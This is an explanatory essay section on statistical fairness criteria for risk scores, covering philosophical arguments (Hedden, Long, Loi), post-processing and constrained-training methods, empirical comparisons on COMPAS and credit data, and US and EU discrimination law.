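Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) bases a philosophical argument on the same effect. In its example, each person is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the label as the score and predict heads whenever it is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better, and the method doesn't use the room.

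| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Overall error rate | 4 of 20 = 20% | 8 of 20 = 40% |

Room A has mostly clear cases and room B has only borderline ones, so the method makes more mistakes in room B. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness and shows that the method violates all of them except calibration within groups, even with equal base rates. Since the method is plainly fair, he concludes that none of the other ten criteria can be necessary for fairness. Those ten include predictive parity, so his argument doesn't help Northpointe.

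Hedden's conclusion applies only to predictions, not to the decisions people base on them. He allows that a violation may be evidence of unfairness, and he is even open to different thresholds for different groups at the decision stage.

Several philosophers have replied that the example leaves out what matters. Hertweck and three colleagues argue that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints (summarised in Hertweck 2023, *People are not coins*). Hedden concedes that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not influence people's features, but he thinks a single counterexample is enough. Lazar and Stone, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, disagree. They think poor performance for a disadvantaged group can be unfair because of past injustice, even if the same statistics would be harmless in an imaginary world.

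Grant replies by changing the criterion. In his version, an error depends on whether a person qualifies for a certain treatment at the time of the decision, not on what happens later by chance. A coin labeled 0.6 qualifies for a prediction of heads even if it lands tails, so the method classifies every coin correctly and the error rates are zero in both rooms. This answers Hedden, but the revised criterion is much harder to test than the one ProPublica used, because an auditor can count arrests but nobody can observe whether a particular defendant's true risk was above the threshold.

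### Whose risk is it?

Long attacks equal false positive rates more directly. He imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course and whose B grades are correct 80% of the time in each section.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to A papers | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

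Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that this was four times as likely to happen in his section as in Section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the same teacher would have graded his paper by the same standard there. Long argues that a difference between groups is not grounds for a complaint of unfairness if it gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group.

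He adds that if unequal false positive rates were unfair in themselves, there would always be some reason to equalise them. Yet nobody thinks the teacher should raise the grades in Section 2. He makes the same point with his example of a flag that benefits defendants.

The argument about Filbert works because his paper would be the same in either section, but a defendant's record might be different if he belonged to another race. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a Black defendant could have scored lower had he been white, so he has a reason to prefer the other group. Long would say that the fault then lies in the record. He thinks COMPAS is probably miscalibrated as a measure of offending, because it predicts arrests, and that someone should correct this directly.

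Long is also wrong to claim that, under a single threshold and a calibrated score, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR. If the ten coins labelled 0.4 in Hedden's room B were labelled 0.3 instead, the room's base rate would fall to 45%, but its FPR would be 4 out of 11, or 36%, still above room A's 30%. This error barely affects Long's argument, which applies to whichever group has the higher FPR.

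Long suggests that part of the appeal of equal false positive rates comes from cases without uncertainty. Suppose a guide knows that 50 men and 100 women are all short enough for a caving trip but has only 120 places. A fair lottery gives everyone the same 20% chance of missing out. (Long gives 25%, but 30 out of 150 is 20%.) The share of suitable people left behind is the same for men and women, which looks like predictive equality. A guide who has to guess people's heights from their stride length cannot run that lottery, because she does not know who is short enough to enter it.

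Filbert's chance of an error was 20% given that he got a B, and 40% given that he wrote an A paper. Both figures are correct. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, offer a principle for choosing between them. People who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects, whatever their group. A conference poster on the principle, *Fair equality of chances*, sets out two cases:

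- If the true outcome justifies unequal treatment and the decision is the benefit, the principle gives equalized odds. People who would not reoffend should have the same chance of release.
- If the decision justifies the inequality and the outcome is the benefit, the principle gives equal predictive values. Patients whom doctors select for the same operation should, for example, have the same chance of recovery.

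Under this principle, the two sides disagree about what justifies detention. Someone has a reason to want equal error rates if they think that only actual future violence could justify it, but not if they think a high risk of violence is enough.

### How a calibrated score can discriminate

Hedden and Long both regard calibration as necessary for fairness, at least in ordinary cases, but neither thinks it is sufficient. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate why it isn't with the example of a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. He announces a 30% risk threshold for everybody. His score uses all the available information for Black defendants but ignores it for white defendants, assigning them all the average risk of 20%. The risk levels below are from their example, but the numbers of people are invented.

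| Score | Black defendants | Of whom reoffend | White defendants | Of whom reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 400 | 80 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Detained | 200 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The score is calibrated within both groups, and both have the same threshold. If the white defendants have the same mix of risks as the Black defendants, 200 of them are as dangerous as the 200 Black defendants in jail, yet all of them go free. The false positive rate is 120 out of 800, or 15%, for Black defendants and zero for white defendants. Comparing error rates would therefore flag this disparity, which a calibration test would miss.

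A score built honestly would produce the same table if nothing in the data distinguished one white defendant from another, so the table would not prove that the official had cheated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also describe a way to hide the manipulation by adding random noise to the favoured group's information before fitting the model. The scores then cluster around the average, remain calibrated and look ordinary. An auditor who has only the scores and outcomes cannot tell whether the information was poor to begin with or someone degraded it. She needs the inputs too, to test whether a fuller model would distinguish between people with similar scores.

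American lenders once did something similar to the disfavoured group through redlining, when they judged applicants by neighbourhood and ignored evidence that individuals were creditworthy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that makers of risk scores leave out information on purpose, but carelessness can have the same effect. Their model of the Broward data ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Lazar and Stone's standard would cover this kind of neglect, because they hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others.

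Removing race from a model can also make it miscalibrated. In the diabetes study, a model without race or ethnicity estimated a 1.15% risk for some Asian patients when nearly 2% of them had the disease. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated that this model would fail to recommend screening for almost 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit. It would also send about 9% of white patients for tests that were not worthwhile. A more accurate model helps both groups here, which is the kind of remedy Hellman recommends.

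Hu (2025), as the encyclopedia reports, challenges the idea that calibration gives a score the same meaning for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups at once. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants score 0.6, and 60 of each reoffend. If half of each group are men, and 40 of the 50 men reoffend but only 20 of the 50 women do, the score is calibrated by race but not by sex, since it corresponds to a risk of 80% for men and 40% for women. Only a perfect predictor would be calibrated for every group. Supporters of calibration can reply that they require it only for socially important groups, but then they need a moral argument about which groups those are, and they can no longer claim that the score means the same for everyone.

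Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that calibration is necessary either. He argues that people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Long's example of a court that detains at a score of 8 is a good answer when someone applies one cutoff without knowing that the same score means different things for different groups. The example has less force when the decision-maker knows about the miscalibration and corrects for it.

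### Disagreements of fact and of value

Some of these disputes would shrink with better evidence:

| Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| How much safety would equal false positive rates cost? | Offending under each rule, over the time people would really spend in jail |
| Do arrests misstate one group's risk? | Victim reports and surveys of offending |
| Does detention do more harm to one group? | Jobs, housing and family life after detention |
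| Does the score ignore useful information about one group? | A fuller model fitted to the original inputs |
| Do the error rates differ only because one group has more borderline cases? | The distribution of risk on each side of the threshold |

Data could not settle the remaining questions. According to the encyclopedia, both sides accept that like cases deserve like treatment, but they disagree about which cases are alike. Defenders of equal error rates compare people with the same true outcome, while defenders of a single threshold compare people with the same evidence. It is also a moral question how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one violent crime, and whether a history of injustice can make a prediction unfair or only gives society a reason to act.

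Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates procedural fairness from distributive justice and argues that the procedural part rests on a single formal criterion. Hedden draws a similar boundary and compares prediction to a congestion charge. If the charge falls hardest on the poor, a government can cut their taxes instead of redesigning it. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate score while the state changes what happens to the people flagged. Hedden admits that the better policy may be politically impossible, and that the maker of a score often controls nothing else. He accepts that it is then sometimes right to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm because of its effects.

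For detention before trial, the case against exact predictive equality seems stronger than the case for it, because the rule can require a court to detain a less dangerous person and release a more dangerous one to equalize error rates between groups. But that doesn't make a gap like Broward's acceptable. If the gap comes from biased arrests, the remedy is a better measure of offending, and if it comes from missing information, the remedy is a better model. If needless detention does more harm to one group, that group should have a higher threshold. If none of these explains the gap, someone has to decide how much safety to give up for more equal error rates, and the public should be able to see who decided and how much safety they gave up.

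## Changing a classifier so that it meets the criterion

Developers can reduce a gap in error rates by altering the training data, constraining the model during training, or changing only the decisions based on the model. The last approach, called post-processing, is the simplest. Hardt and colleagues proposed a version of it in the 2016 paper that defined equal opportunity and equalized odds. Their method works even if the model's inner workings are secret, because it needs only the model's outputs, each person's group, and past cases with known outcomes.

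### Finding a point both groups can reach

The hypothetical classifier with equal PPVs and equal TPRs flags 700 people correctly and 300 wrongly in group A, and 420 correctly and 180 wrongly in group B. It satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds. Hardt's method for reaching equalized odds has four steps.

1. Plot each group as a point, with its FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical axis. Group A is at (30%, 70%) and group B at (12.9%, 70%).
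2. Find every point each group could reach by changing some decisions at random. Flagging nobody gives (0%, 0%), and flagging everybody gives (100%, 100%). Reversing every decision gives (70%, 30%) in group A and (87.1%, 30%) in group B. Mixtures of these rules fill a four-sided shape for each group, with these points and the original one as its corners.
3. Keep the points that lie in both shapes. Group A's shape is entirely inside group B's, so any point group A can reach is a candidate.
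4. Choose the cheapest candidate. Costs add up in proportion to the error rates, so no point is cheaper than the cheapest corner. If both kinds of error cost the same, that corner is group A's original point, with 1,200 errors across the two groups. Flagging nobody would make 1,600.

For equal opportunity, the groups need only the same height on the graph, and each can have its own FPR.

Group A can therefore stay where it is, while group B has to move to (30%, 70%). Let u be the share of flagged people in group B who keep their flags, and v the share of unflagged people who get one. Then

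0.70u + 0.30v = 0.70 (the TPR)

0.129u + 0.871v = 0.30 (the FPR)

The solution is u = 0.91 and v = 0.21, so the classifier has to unflag a random 9% of group B's flagged people and flag a random 21% of its unflagged people.

| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 420 | 420 |
| Wrongly flagged | 180 | 420 |
| Missed | 180 | 180 |
| Rightly left unflagged | 1,220 | 980 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 70% |
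| PPV | 70% | 50% |

Members of group A face the same decisions as before, while 240 more people in group B are wrongly flagged. If a flag means jail, the change doesn't seem to help anyone.

Suppose instead that a false positive adds twice as much to the total loss as a false negative. The original classifier is still worth using in both groups, and its total loss is 1,440, compared with 1,600 for flagging nobody. But moving group B to group A's point would raise the loss to 1,920, so flagging nobody is the way to satisfy equalized odds with the lowest loss.

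### Why equal opportunity needs only one threshold per group

Randomly changing yes-or-no decisions is wasteful because it ignores which cases were close. If the model produces a score, a designer can do better by moving the thresholds. A group's ROC curve plots its TPR against its FPR at every threshold, from (0%, 0%) to (100%, 100%).

Equal opportunity constrains only the TPR, so a single threshold for each group is enough. As the threshold falls, a group's TPR rises from 0% to 100%, so the designer can choose any TPR and find the threshold that gives it in each group. To find the TPR with the lowest loss, Hardt and colleagues use the fact that the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the TPR. A computer can compare the loss at two TPRs, discard the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeat. Hardt and colleagues assume that the ROC curve has no gaps, but COMPAS has only ten possible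 scores, so matching the groups' TPRs exactly would usually still require some randomness.

Equalized odds requires groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. With one threshold per group, both rates can match only where the groups' ROC curves cross, which may be only at the ends, where the classifier flags everybody or nobody. The solution is to give a group two thresholds, flagging everyone above the higher one, nobody below the lower one, and a random share of the people in between. This reaches points below the group's curve but none above it, so the best shared points follow whichever group's curve is lower. The group whose outcomes are easier to predict therefore gets a less accurate rule than its scores allow.

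Hardt and colleagues also proved that post-processing can be as good as any other method. If the score is the true probability of the event given all the available information, no classifier that satisfies equalized odds has a lower expected loss than the best one derived from that score. The guarantee weakens gradually as the score gets worse. For example, if the share of people above any threshold, for each group and outcome, is within one percentage point of what the true probability would give, and each error has a loss of at most 1, the extra expected loss is at most 2√2 × 0.01, or about 0.03 per person. The result may still be poor in absolute terms, and they recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

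### What each rule would cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues applied the criteria to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, belonging to Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. Here Y = 1 means that a person repays, and being flagged means getting a loan. A person defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months. Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender that breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so lending to a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would repay.

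| Rule | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per group, at the score where 82% of that group repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | The same for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, so that equal shares of repayers qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per group, with random decisions in between | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | One per group, so that equal shares of all applicants qualify | 69.8% |

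Under the race-blind rule, Black people who would repay had a much harder time qualifying than other repayers, while under statistical parity they had an easier time. Equal opportunity removed the difference at less than a quarter of the cost of statistical parity.

Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted repayment best for white people. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that accuracy, while equalized odds requires it to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would repay them.

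The ranking is probably more informative than the exact percentages. The authors counted a default on any account, partly because this measure shows the difference between their two criteria more clearly. At the same cutoff, the chance of defaulting on a particular new loan was only about 2%.

### Who pays for poor predictions

Hardt and colleagues defend these costs mainly because they fall on the lender. A lender that only maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group. Qualified members of that group then lose out, and they can do nothing about it. Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve the same share of repayers in that group as in others. If it cannot identify them well, it also lends to more defaulters, but it can cut those losses by collecting better data. Equalized odds gives it a stronger incentive to do so, because poor predictions for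 even a tiny group limit the accuracy allowed for everyone.

The argument works for loans because the lender bears most of the cost of a false positive. In detention, a false positive is a needless night in jail, and people in group B would spend those nights in jail because the predictions about group A are poor. A court would have the same incentive to improve its score only if it cared enough about those 240 people.

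### Two causes that no error-rate test can separate

Anyone correcting a gap would like to know what caused it, but Hardt and colleagues proved that the cause cannot always be identified from outcomes, scores and groups alone. They constructed two situations with identical data but different causes. In both, the group G and the outcome Y take the values 1 and −1. Half of the people are in each group, and the share who repay (Y = 1) is 88% in group 1 and 12% in group −1.

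- **Profiling.** Each person has a financial record, equal to Y plus random noise, which depends on the group only through Y. The most accurate score adds the group to the record: R = record + G.
- **Wealth.** Each person's chance of repaying depends only on wealth, and wealth differs between the groups. The most accurate score is wealth itself: R = wealth.

The proof compares the score R in the two situations.

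1. In the profiling case, R equals G + Y + noise. In group 1, 88% of people therefore have scores centred on 2 and 12% have scores centred on 0. In group −1, 12% have scores centred on 0 and 88% on −2.
2. In the wealth case, Hardt and colleagues simply give wealth this same distribution within each group.
3. In the profiling case, Bayes' theorem gives a person with score r a chance of repaying of 1/(1 + e^(−2r)), whatever their group. In the wealth case, the authors make this the chance of repaying for someone with wealth r.
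4. The group, score and outcome therefore have the same joint distribution in both cases. So does the best score that satisfies equalized odds, which is R − G in each.

| | Profiling | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score, R | Record + G | Wealth |
| Equalized-odds score, R − G | Record | Wealth − G |
| Effect of the correction | Removes group membership from the score | Adds group membership to the score |

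An auditor who sees only scores, groups and outcomes must reach the same verdict on the profiling score and the wealth score. Yet many people would call the first discriminatory and the second fair, or at least much less objectionable. Seeing the features would not resolve this either, unless the auditor knew what they mean or how they cause one another. Hardt and colleagues conclude that their criteria can point to possible problems but cannot prove that a classifier is fair or unfair. Applying the correction automatically whenever an audit finds a gap would therefore be unwise.

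### Building the constraint into training

Hardt's method requires each person's group to make a decision. Zafar and colleagues wanted a classifier that didn't need that information at decision time, so they applied the constraint during training instead.

Their classifier draws a boundary through the data and flags everyone on one side. A direct limit on the gap in FPRs is hard to impose, because the rates jump whenever the boundary crosses a person. Zafar and colleagues instead limit a quantity that changes smoothly, the covariance between group membership and how far misclassified people are from the boundary:

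covariance = (1/N) × sum of (z − z̄) × g

Here z is 0 or 1 depending on the person's group, and z̄ is its average. To control the FPR, g is minus the distance from the boundary for anyone the classifier wrongly flags, and zero for everyone else. Training then finds the most accurate boundary that keeps the covariance in the range from −c to c. A smaller c makes the constraint stricter. A similar constraint controls the FNR, and training can use both at once.

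The covariance is only a proxy for the gap. Suppose two groups are the same size, and one has three false positives at a distance of 1 while the other has one at a distance of 3. The covariance is zero, but the first group has three times as many false positives. The formula also averages over the whole group, not only the people without the event, so it can leave a gap in FPRs when base rates differ. A later version in *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019) computes the covariance over only the people relevant to the chosen criterion.

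Zafar and colleagues tested the 2017 method on 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. They trained their own model on half of the defendants and tested it on the rest, repeating this with five random splits. A baseline method retrained the model with growing penalties for errors in the group that had more of them. The table gives the results when each method was set to equalise both error rates.

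| Method | Accuracy | FPR, Black minus white | FNR, Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 66.8% | +18 points | −30 points |
| Zafar's constraint | 66.1% | +3 points | −11 points |
| Growing penalties | 66.0% | +1 point | −9 points |
| Hardt's post-processing | 64.5% | −1 point | −1 point |

Zafar's constraint kept more accuracy than Hardt's method but left a substantial gap in false negative rates, while Hardt's method nearly closed the gaps in both false negative and false positive rates. Zafar and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to the small training set of 2,639 people. Race was one of the inputs in this test, so the COMPAS results do not show how well the constraint works without it. On synthetic data, leaving group membership out of the inputs lowered accuracy by roughly another five points.

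COMPAS is a relatively easy case because the group with the higher false positive rate (FPR) has the lower false negative rate (FNR), and reducing one gap also reduces the other. In one of Zafar's invented datasets, a single group had both the higher FPR and the higher FNR. Equalising the FNRs widened the FPR gap from 25 points to 55, and equalising both rates cut accuracy from 80% to 69%.

A classifier trained in this way can still treat groups differently through other features. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2018) illustrates this with simulated hiring data in which work experience predicts who is suitable and hair length does not. An unconstrained model was 96% accurate but hired women at only 26% of the rate for men. A model that used sex during training, but not when deciding, brought the hiring rates close together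 by rewarding long hair. It was only 74% accurate, and it rejected some short-haired women the first model would have hired.

Lipton and colleagues proved that separate thresholds are at least as accurate as any such indirect method when both give every group the same share of positive decisions. Separate thresholds also rank people within each group by their estimated chance of success, so no applicant is rejected because of her haircut. The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows each person's chance of success, and it concerns equal shares of positive decisions rather than equal error rates.

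### Comparisons of the methods

Researchers have since published hundreds of papers claiming to improve on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that many of the comparisons with post-processing were unfair, because some methods started from a better underlying model and others only had to bring the error rates close together, while post-processing had to make them exactly equal.

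The remedy is a procedure called unprocessing, which takes a model trained under a fairness constraint and chooses new thresholds for each group to maximise accuracy alone. This shows how accurate the model's scores are. The model with the most accurate scores is then post-processed to every level of tolerance, from exact equality upwards.

They trained 11,000 models in 11 tests on six datasets, most of them drawn from American census data on income, employment and other topics. In every test, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of tolerance, within the margin of error. Post-processing also takes little computation, while one of the constrained training methods took about ten times as long as training the ordinary model.

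On three of the five main census datasets, however, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Those methods seem to have helped by producing better scores, perhaps because they used more computing power. Cruz and Hardt tested only data in tables, not images or text, and left out COMPAS because of known faults in its data. They take no position on whether error rates should be equal.

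Post-processing also reduces accuracy less if the criterion allows a small difference in error rates. If the error rates in the invented example may differ by 5 percentage points, post-processing can keep all of group B's flags and add flags for only 14% of the group's unflagged people. Accuracy for group B then falls to 75% instead of 70%.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview, holds that constrained training, not post-processing, typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because it optimises the two together. That sounds plausible, but Cruz and Hardt's results count against it for tabular data where the decision-maker may use group membership. Developers seem to prefer constrained training. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found it in 44.8% of the GitHub projects it sampled,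 compared with 17.2% for post-processing.

Combining constrained training with post-processing seems to achieve little. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tested the combination, and the results generally fell between those of each method alone. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared methods on synthetic data, which are computer-generated records with noise added to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Post-processing reduced disparities most reliably there too, except for one method designed to preserve calibration while equalising error rates, which had the most variable results.

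Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, shows how a standard tool can fail in ordinary use. He applied the post-processing function in Fairlearn, a popular software package, to eight prediction tasks. The table gives some of the results for equalized odds. Each figure is the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, in percentage points, before or after the correction.

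| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 54 → 6 | 52 → 47 | 52 → 2 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 70 → 65 | 69 → 73 | 100 → 66 |
| Use of health care | 3 → 3 | 5 → 7 | 6 → 4 |
| Students' maths results | 20 → 19 | 26 → 18 | 31 → 11 |
| Default on farm loans | 0.5 → 5 | – | 7 → 18 |

Some of these numbers reflect measurement problems. The 100-point gap in the COMPAS data comes from comparing groups that include seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduces the gap to 30 points.

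The random forests had a different problem, which was that they fit their training cases almost perfectly and Narla had chosen the thresholds on those same cases, so the thresholds did not suit new people. Under a statistical-parity constraint, the gap in the student data rose from 24 points to 36. When he chose the thresholds on cases the model had not seen, the gap fell to 1 point instead. A developer should therefore use one set of cases to choose the thresholds and another to check them.

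Narla suggests that correction tends to help when the original gap is large and may backfire when it is small. Correction for statistical parity narrowed 9 of the 14 gaps above 20 points, and 13 of 14 once he excluded the small groups. It widened 3 of the 4 gaps below 5 points. Four cases from two lending datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, but there is little reason to risk correcting a gap that may be only noise.

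### Post-processing for predictive parity

Someone who sides with Northpointe can use similar methods to equalise PPVs. Chouldechova's identity implies that all points with a given PPV lie on a straight line through the origin of Hardt's graph. For a PPV of 70%, the slope of the line (TPR/FPR) is 2.3 in group A and 5.4 in group B, so the two lines meet only at the origin, where the classifier flags nobody.

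Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use this geometry to find compromises between the criteria. If the PPVs may differ slightly, each line widens into a wedge, and a computer can search the wedges for points that also keep the error rates close. Their method tries a range of target PPVs, finds the acceptable points that lose the least accuracy for each, and then mixes thresholds to reach them. On COMPAS and census income data, they report achieving approximate statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, while changing few decisions and losing close to the least accuracy possible. This is consistent with the theorem because none of the three holds exactly.

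*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) uses a stricter definition of predictive parity, under which both the PPV and the false omission rate, the share of unflagged people who have the event, must be exactly equal across groups. The method starts with scores that are calibrated within each group. For any share of a group that the classifier flags, flagging the people with the highest scores, and choosing at random among those tied at the cutoff, gives the highest possible PPV and the lowest possible false omission rate. Assigning some flags regardless of score moves both rates towards the group's base rate. The method maps the pairs of rates each group can reach, keeps those that both groups can reach, and searches along the edge of this overlap for the pair that gives the highest accuracy.

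They tried it on credit scores for Black and white Americans, where a flag again means a loan:

| | Most accurate rule | With predictive parity |
|---|---|---|
| PPV, white and Black applicants | 91% and 79% | 91% in both groups |
| False omission rate, white and Black applicants | 20% and 13% | 23% in both groups |
| Accuracy | 88.2% | 86.8% |

Accuracy falls only slightly, but the change harms Black applicants most. A group's base rate is the average of its PPV and its false omission rate, weighted by the shares who do and do not get loans. Whatever the base rate, these figures imply that the share of Black applicants who get a loan falls by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, while the share of white applicants who get one falls by at most 4 points. Black applicants who would have repaid also get fewer loans than before, which is the opposite of what equal opportunity is meant to achieve.

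In the COMPAS data, the most accurate rule of this kind flags every Black defendant with a score of at least 5. For white defendants, it is close to a threshold of 6, with some randomness. A white defendant with a score of 5 could therefore go unflagged, while every Black defendant with that score would be flagged. Enforcing predictive parity exactly can thus mean treating defendants with the same score differently based on race.

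Benger and Ligett note that as the number of groups grows, there may be no pair of rates that all of them can reach. Their method can also find the classifier closest to equalized odds among those that satisfy predictive parity.

### Group membership and the law

Separate thresholds make group membership part of each decision, which discrimination law often restricts. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which arises when an apparently neutral practice harms a protected group without justification. Lipton and colleagues explain that disparate treatment includes decisions explicitly based on a protected characteristic. An organisation that sets separate thresholds to reduce a disparate impact may therefore face a claim of disparate treatment.

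The clearest American rule is about hiring. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who applied Hardt's method to such a test would break this rule.

Courts and other public bodies must also satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) interprets the doctrine behind the ruling as targeting racial classifications that favour one group in individual decisions. A separate risk threshold for each race seems to fit that description. The paper argues that companies may still search for a less discriminatory model, and that civil rights statutes already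 require them to avoid unnecessary disparate impacts. Such a search is possible because models with similar accuracy can produce different disparities.

The legal status of constrained training is less clear. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern. Lipton and colleagues think that designing a fairer test in advance fits that ruling well, and training under a constraint resembles designing such a test. But they also argue that if the other features reveal everyone's group, a model trained this way should be no less legally suspect than one that uses the group openly.

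Some scholars think technical papers exaggerate the legal obstacles. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) criticizes these papers for often treating any use of a protected variable as disparate treatment. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that eliminating differential treatment should not itself count as disparate treatment. That position is reasonable where a score misjudges one group, but an American lender or court that relied on it today would take a considerable legal risk.

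European law depends less on motive. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) contrasts the American requirement of an intention to discriminate with the EU concept of direct discrimination, which depends on the grounds for a decision. If a bank sets different thresholds for different ethnic groups, and as a result only one of two applicants with the same score gets a loan, the bank's good intentions are unlikely to be a complete defence. EU equality directives let member states adopt positive action to compensate for disadvantage, but it is uncertain whether an error-rate correction would qualify.

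The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This makes it easier to measure error rates by group, and perhaps to retrain a model, but the provision does not itself authorize setting a different threshold for each group.
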